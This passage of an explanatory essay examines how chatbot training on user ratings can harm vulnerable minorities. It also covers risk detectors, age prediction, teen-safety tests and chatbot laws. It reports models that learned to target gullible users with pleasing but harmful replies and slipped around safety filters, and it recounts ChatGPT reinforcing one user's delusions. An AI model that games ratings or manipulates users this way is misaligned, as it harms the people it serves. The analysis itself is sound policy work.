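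The sign estimator is guaranteed to work only if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Concentrated harm violates this condition because most people gain a little and a few lose a lot. In the 70/30 example, 51% of choices favour the new option, so the sign estimator would also wrongly rank it first. Even when the estimator works perfectly, it recovers only the average utility.

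Developers can also keep raters' disagreement in their training data. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training on every individual rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict for each answer. This is an easy improvement when a minority notices a problem that others miss, but it works only if someone in the sample gives the harmful answer a low rating.

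Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, proposes that models learn each person's preferences instead of pooling everyone's. A model could do this through, for instance, a small set of parameters for each user or a record of past conversations, and would aim to give each user the replies she prefers. Gârbacea argues that this would help people with unusual preferences without making the model worse for anyone else, and cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on a benchmark of personalised tasks.

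That argument is convincing for preferences about length, formality or technical detail, but less so for someone who wants a chatbot to approve of her gambling. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of psychological manipulation and suggests keeping the same safety limits for all users. But Williams and colleagues tried to enforce such limits with filters in their experiments, and the model learned subtler ways around them. They expect that giving each user a separate model would make targeting worse.

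### When users approve of what harms them

None of these methods solves the problem if vulnerable users prefer the harmful reply. The table shows three of the objectives applied to the invented ratings from earlier, without penalties for changing the model.

| What training raises | Honest advice for everyone | Encouragement for the 2% only |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 7.90 | 8.02 |
| Approval in the least satisfied group | 3 | 8 |
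| Each user's own approval | 8 for most users, 3 for the 2% | 8 for most users, 9 for the 2% |

All three objectives favour targeting. Max-min training favours it most strongly because it prioritises raising the low ratings for honest advice. The moral case for max-min concerns people's well-being, so it does not apply to a measure that rises while well-being falls. A better estimate of average preferences would not help either, because the 2% do prefer encouragement in the moment.

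Group methods also require knowing which group each person belongs to. Grouping users by age, for example, would not help if gameable users were spread evenly across ages, because raising the lowest group's average would be the same as raising the overall average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a starker example of what averages can hide. In one group, 80% of people prefer an option, and in another group of equal size, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50%.

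The developer could try to infer groups from people's choices. Aouad and colleagues tested a method from *MaxMin-RLHF* that does this. It improved on standard training when it divided people into two groups, but it did worse with three or five groups than with two. A group of 2% would be even harder to find. The chatbot's task is easier because it can respond to any sign that predicts a good rating, even a favourite colour, without anyone having identified the group.

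A company could instead change when it asks for ratings. Suppose the 2% rated the advice a month later and, having seen the consequences, gave honest advice a 6 and encouragement a 2. All three objectives would then favour honest advice for everyone. Later ratings would probably catch some harms people come to regret, but they would miss users who had stopped using the chatbot and users who still believed the false things it had told them.

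## Can groups at risk be protected separately?

The update in the running example would pass every moral criterion if the company could withhold it from exactly the users it would harm. But real companies have to guess who is at risk, based on what people type and how they use the product. When some of the guesses are wrong, the criteria again give different results.

### The running example with an imperfect detector

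Suppose a detector recognises 90% of the small group but wrongly flags 1% of other users, and the company withholds the update from everyone it flags. Among a million users, 18,000 vulnerable people stay at 40, while the 2,000 the detector misses fall to 20. Another 9,800 people are wrongly flagged and don't get a one-point gain.

The average effect is then +0.93, compared with +0.58 if everyone gets the update and +0.98 with a perfect detector. The update now passes at e = 2, and the harm rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. However, it still fails the max-min criterion, as well as a minimum level of 30 and a ten-point limit on individual losses, because each person the detector misses loses as much as before. A fairly good detector will satisfy people who weigh harms against benefits, but not people who set fixed limits.

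### Finding rare conditions

A group of 2% is large compared with the groups that worry companies most. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The table uses invented error rates to show how the same detector would perform with this group, and how a stricter one might.

| Detector | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
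|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 750 | 750 | 499 | 60% |

The sensitive detector is wrong about 88% of the people it flags because its 1% error rate applies to 998,500 people and its 90% success rate to only 1,500. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.14% of other users. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in its own system and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A flag from the sensitive detector is still informative, because a flagged user is about 80 times as likely as the average user to be planning suicide.

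False alarms also add up. If the 1% were a new random selection every week, the detector would wrongly flag about 41% of users at least once in a year. More likely, it would keep flagging many of the same people, such as crime novelists and nurses.

Reviewers could check the flags before the company acted on them. If they confirmed 90% of the real cases and rejected 95% of the false ones, about 71% of the confirmed flags would be right. But a service with 800 million weekly users would have nine million flags to check each week. At five minutes each, that would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

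### What a false alarm costs

The sensitive detector produces about 7.4 false alarms for every true one. By the utilitarian criterion, a response to its flags is worthwhile only if it helps a person in real danger more than 7.4 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake.

Showing a helpline number easily meets this standard, because a user who doesn't need it loses a few seconds. Switching the conversation to a more cautious model is worse for users who don't need it. A nurse who asks about overdoses might get a vague answer, and a grieving user might find that the chatbot has suddenly become stiff.

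An alert to a parent reveals something the teenager chose not to say at home, and the company can't take it back. Even a correct alert can do harm if the parent is causing the teenager's distress. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was never at risk. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control*, OpenAI planned to notify parents first and involve the police only in rare emergencies when it couldn't reach the parents.

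The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's standard for contacting the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company judged that the conversations of an 18-year-old user in Canada did not meet that standard. Police later identified the user as the suspect in a shooting that killed eight people. A lower standard might have led OpenAI to warn the police, but one case can't show how many harmless users it would also have reported.

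It makes sense to use a sensitive detector for mild responses and a strict one for drastic responses. The strict detector in the table produces only two false alarms for every three true ones, but it misses half the people in danger. A limit on individual losses doesn't determine how strict a detector should be, because a missed crisis and a mistaken police visit can each cause one person a severe loss.

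### Advice that is safe for most people

Besides recognising a crisis, a company may need to know about a user's health, money or family to give safe advice. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this information changes safety ratings. The researchers put questions about health and personal finances, based on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

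OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with a client's profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With a profile, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability. The rating that ignored the user was therefore roughly right, or slightly too low, for clients with low vulnerability.

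Users might solve this problem by describing their circumstances. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five details about the client to each question and collected new answers. With five details, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The details that professionals considered most relevant were nearly the same as those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and scores did not differ significantly between the two sets.

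The exact scores are uncertain because a model assigned them and nobody compared its ratings with those of human experts. The model may mark an answer down whenever it reads a long list of problems. The professionals also had to describe the risks that unsafe advice posed to each client, which made lower scores for vulnerable clients likely. And since no real person followed the advice, the study can't show how much harm it would do. The study still gives companies a reason not to rely on safety tests that leave out information about the user. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might know enough to do better, but Kempermann and colleagues did not test memory or long conversations.

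### Safer models and break reminders

By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It had also improved its default model and added other safeguards, so the fall in substandard replies described earlier doesn't show how much moving conversations helped.

Detecting that a user is at risk helps only if someone acts on it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's belief that he had to save the world. Recognising the problem seems to have been easier than responding to it in this case, though a single conversation doesn't show how often the tools would flag harmless conversations.

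Companies can also respond to behaviour that needs no interpretation, such as a very long session. After an early study of heavy users, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during such sessions. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some employees thought the study was too small and badly designed, and the company adopted the idea only months later. Their doubts were reasonable, but a reminder is such a small interruption that weak evidence could have justified trying it.

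### Guessing users' ages

Minors are much easier to identify than people in crisis because there are so many of them. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage weekly users, roughly a tenth of its total. If a system recognised 88% of them and mistook 5% of 900 million adults for minors, it would place 88 million minors and 45 million adults in a teen version, so about two thirds of the people placed there would be minors.

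The 88% figure matches that report, according to which OpenAI's system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. That would be 12 million young people. The 5% figure is invented.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the system uses to predict age, including the user's stated age, the age of the account and the times of day the user is active. When the system is unsure, it applies the safer version. This way it misses fewer minors, but more adults have to prove their age with a selfie or an official document to regain full access.

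TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who had to hand over more personal details because ChatGPT had misjudged their age. An outside company, Persona, checks users' ages. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI called its approach "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers it worthwhile.

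### The October 2026 tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. It is the same chatbot with different settings, which limit sensitive content, suggest breaks and encourage students to work through problems themselves. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders.

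For the tests mentioned earlier, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts on accounts registered to teenagers before and after the launch. The table lists the institute's main findings, from *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, alongside OpenAI's replies to Fried (2026), from *Not safe for kids*.

| Safeguard | What testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Parental alerts | No alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts | Linking takes several hours, and much of the testing happened before it was complete |
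| Crisis referrals | ChatGPT missed more than one in four that were warranted | Its larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching users under 18 |
| Age prediction | Accounts registered to adults never switched, even when testers said they were 13 | The system needs several signals and up to two weeks, and adds weaker protections meanwhile |
| Study Hours, when the chatbot is meant to tutor | Teenagers could leave the tutoring mode easily | The flexibility is deliberate |

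Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that ChatGPT's answers in crises were generally shorter and better than before. Common Sense Media's verdict was harsh even though, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates.

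The dispute over alerts is hard to settle from outside. Siegel replied that several accounts had passed the initial activation period and still produced no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that more than three hours had passed since some accounts were linked, which may not be enough if linking takes "several hours". Testers received alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the Institute concluded that alerts depend on a user's history rather than on how serious a message is. But those accounts had also had time to finish linking, so the pattern fits OpenAI's explanation too. Leaving new accounts for a week before testing them could distinguish the two explanations.

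If alerts depend on history, OpenAI may have chosen this to avoid false alarms. But a parent would then get no alert when a teenager with no such history becomes suicidal in one evening. OpenAI has promised to send alerts within an hour once accounts are linked.

Tech Times UK also reports that 450 prompts produced only two alerts, although child psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. These figures don't mean the system caught two cases out of 251, because a message that calls for a helpline number does not always call for an alert to a parent, and one alert may cover a whole conversation. The missed crisis referrals are stronger evidence of failure, because showing a helpline number takes so little effort that a company has hardly any reason not to do it. OpenAI's reply doesn't refute this finding, since the number of teenagers who see a hotline can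 rise while many who need one still don't see it.

Safeguards that often fail may also change how parents behave. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the new version behaves much like the old one and parents won't be able to tell. A parent who expects an alert may stop asking questions, and the teenager could then be worse off than if the company had promised nothing.

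### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots combine separate protection for users at risk with rules that cover everyone. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts and to make similar referrals.

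These duties come closest to setting a minimum level of well-being. They direct help to people whose well-being is very low, no matter how few they are or how much other users benefit. But they regulate what the company does, and a company can comply without showing that anyone's well-being improved. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report how many crisis referrals they made each year. These counts will measure how often the systems responded, but not whether the chatbots or the referrals changed what happened to users.

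In long conversations, New York requires operators to remind every user at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, only for users the operator knows are minors. It also requires reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. California's rules give extra protection to a group that is more likely to be harmed, but this resembles priority for the worse off only if minors are worse off. Because the rules apply only to known minors, an operator has fewer duties towards a child it takes for an adult, which weakens its incentive to find out users' ages.

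The European Union's AI Act is closer to a limit on individual losses. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the system benefits other users. It covers effects as well as aims, so it could apply to a chatbot that learned from ratings to exploit teenagers, even if nobody intended this. It is less clear whether the ban would protect a lonely or gullible adult.

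A second European law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Kempermann and colleagues argue that if the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, OpenAI could not meet this duty with tests that ignore who the user is. The duty isn't based on any one criterion, but meeting it would produce evidence needed to apply most of them.

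Courts can impose safeguards too. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those for AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

### Changing the default for everyone

A company does not need to find the people at risk if it makes the product safer for everybody. In the running example, it might be able to release a milder update that harms no one but raises the large group by only 0.9 points.

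| | Full update for everyone | Full update withheld from flagged users | Milder update for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.58 | +0.93 | +0.88 |
| People per million who fall to 20 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

A utilitarian would narrowly prefer the detector. Anyone who sets a minimum level of 30 or a ten-point limit on losses would choose the milder update, and so would a prioritarian with e = 1. If the milder update gained only 0.5 points, that prioritarian would switch to the detector. The choice therefore depends on how much the majority gives up for safety and how many vulnerable people the detector misses.

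Some chatbot behaviour can be changed for everyone with almost no loss to the majority. Hardly anyone benefits when a chatbot agrees that aircraft are inserting thoughts into a user's head, so a company has little reason to restrict the safer reply to users it has identified as psychotic. OpenAI made this kind of change in an update to its default model. In its own tests, chosen to be difficult, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, and from 50% to 97% in conversations about emotional reliance. The model still has to recognise warning signs in what someone writes, but the improvement also reaches a fourteen-year-old who registered as an adult.

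Separate protection works worst for people who hide that they are at risk. Teenagers can enter a false birth date, refuse to link their account or switch to another chatbot, and adults can learn to avoid the words that bring up a helpline number. Most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. If they expect the company to tell their parents, some may stop confiding in the chatbot as well.

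A separate system also has to collect more information from everyone, because a company must analyse all users' private conversations to find the few who are lonely or suicidal. The resulting record of who seems vulnerable could itself be misused. In the experiments where a model learned to target gullible users, the model exploited the kind of signs that a company could use to identify people who need protection.

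Changing the default has its own drawbacks when a feature helps some people and harms others. Romantic role-play might comfort a widower and worsen a teenager's isolation, and removing it would also take it from the widower. It is reasonable to treat them differently by age, which the company can often estimate, and an adult can correct a wrong estimate.

Cutting off people in crisis from a chatbot could do more harm than letting them keep using it. In the earlier hypothetical case, ChatGPT prevented 3,000 people from attempting suicide and led another 1,000 to attempt it. If OpenAI cut off everyone who showed signs of planning suicide, it would prevent those 1,000 attempts, but the other 3,000 people would lose the conversations that had stopped them.
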